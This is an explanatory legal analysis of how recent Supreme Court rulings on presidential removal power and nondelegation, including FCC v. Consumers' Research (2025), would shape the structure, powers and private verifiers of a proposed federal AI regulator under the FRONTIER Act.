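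Congress may now have to choose between giving an AI regulator power and making it independent of the president. The Court did not fully define executive power and said that not every office Congress creates necessarily has it. A body that only tested models and published the results might therefore be able to have members protected from removal, though no court has decided this. *Slaughter* would almost certainly apply to a body that could fine a company or block a release. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Members of Congress voting on an AI regulator now know they would be giving its powers to every future president, and they might need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

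Congress must also set a general policy for the agency and limit its authority. The Constitution forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power, but courts accept broad grants if the statute contains this "intelligible principle." The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices upheld the fees that the FCC collects from telephone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum. The statute also described the services the money could support.

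The opinion also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's actions affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter. A law telling a commission to regulate AI in the public interest would be at greater risk of being struck down than the radio law with the same wording was, because AI is used in so many industries. A law limited to models above a stated threshold and to particular catastrophic harms would be much safer. Congress could probably still let the agency update the threshold, as Winter and Bullock want, if it said what the threshold was meant to identify. Congress would need to grant that power expressly, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law and look for clear authority on major questions.

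Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but thought that grants of power to independent agencies were more suspect than grants to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). *Slaughter* probably weakens that objection, since the president can now control most commissions.

The 2025 decision also bears on the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The Court allowed a private company to calculate the figures for the FCC's fees because the company only advises and the FCC makes the final decision. The bill's verifiers could judge a developer's precautions on the same basis, as long as the Commerce Department kept the power to penalize the developer or stop its model. The developer would have a much stronger constitutional case if Congress let a verifier block a release on its own.
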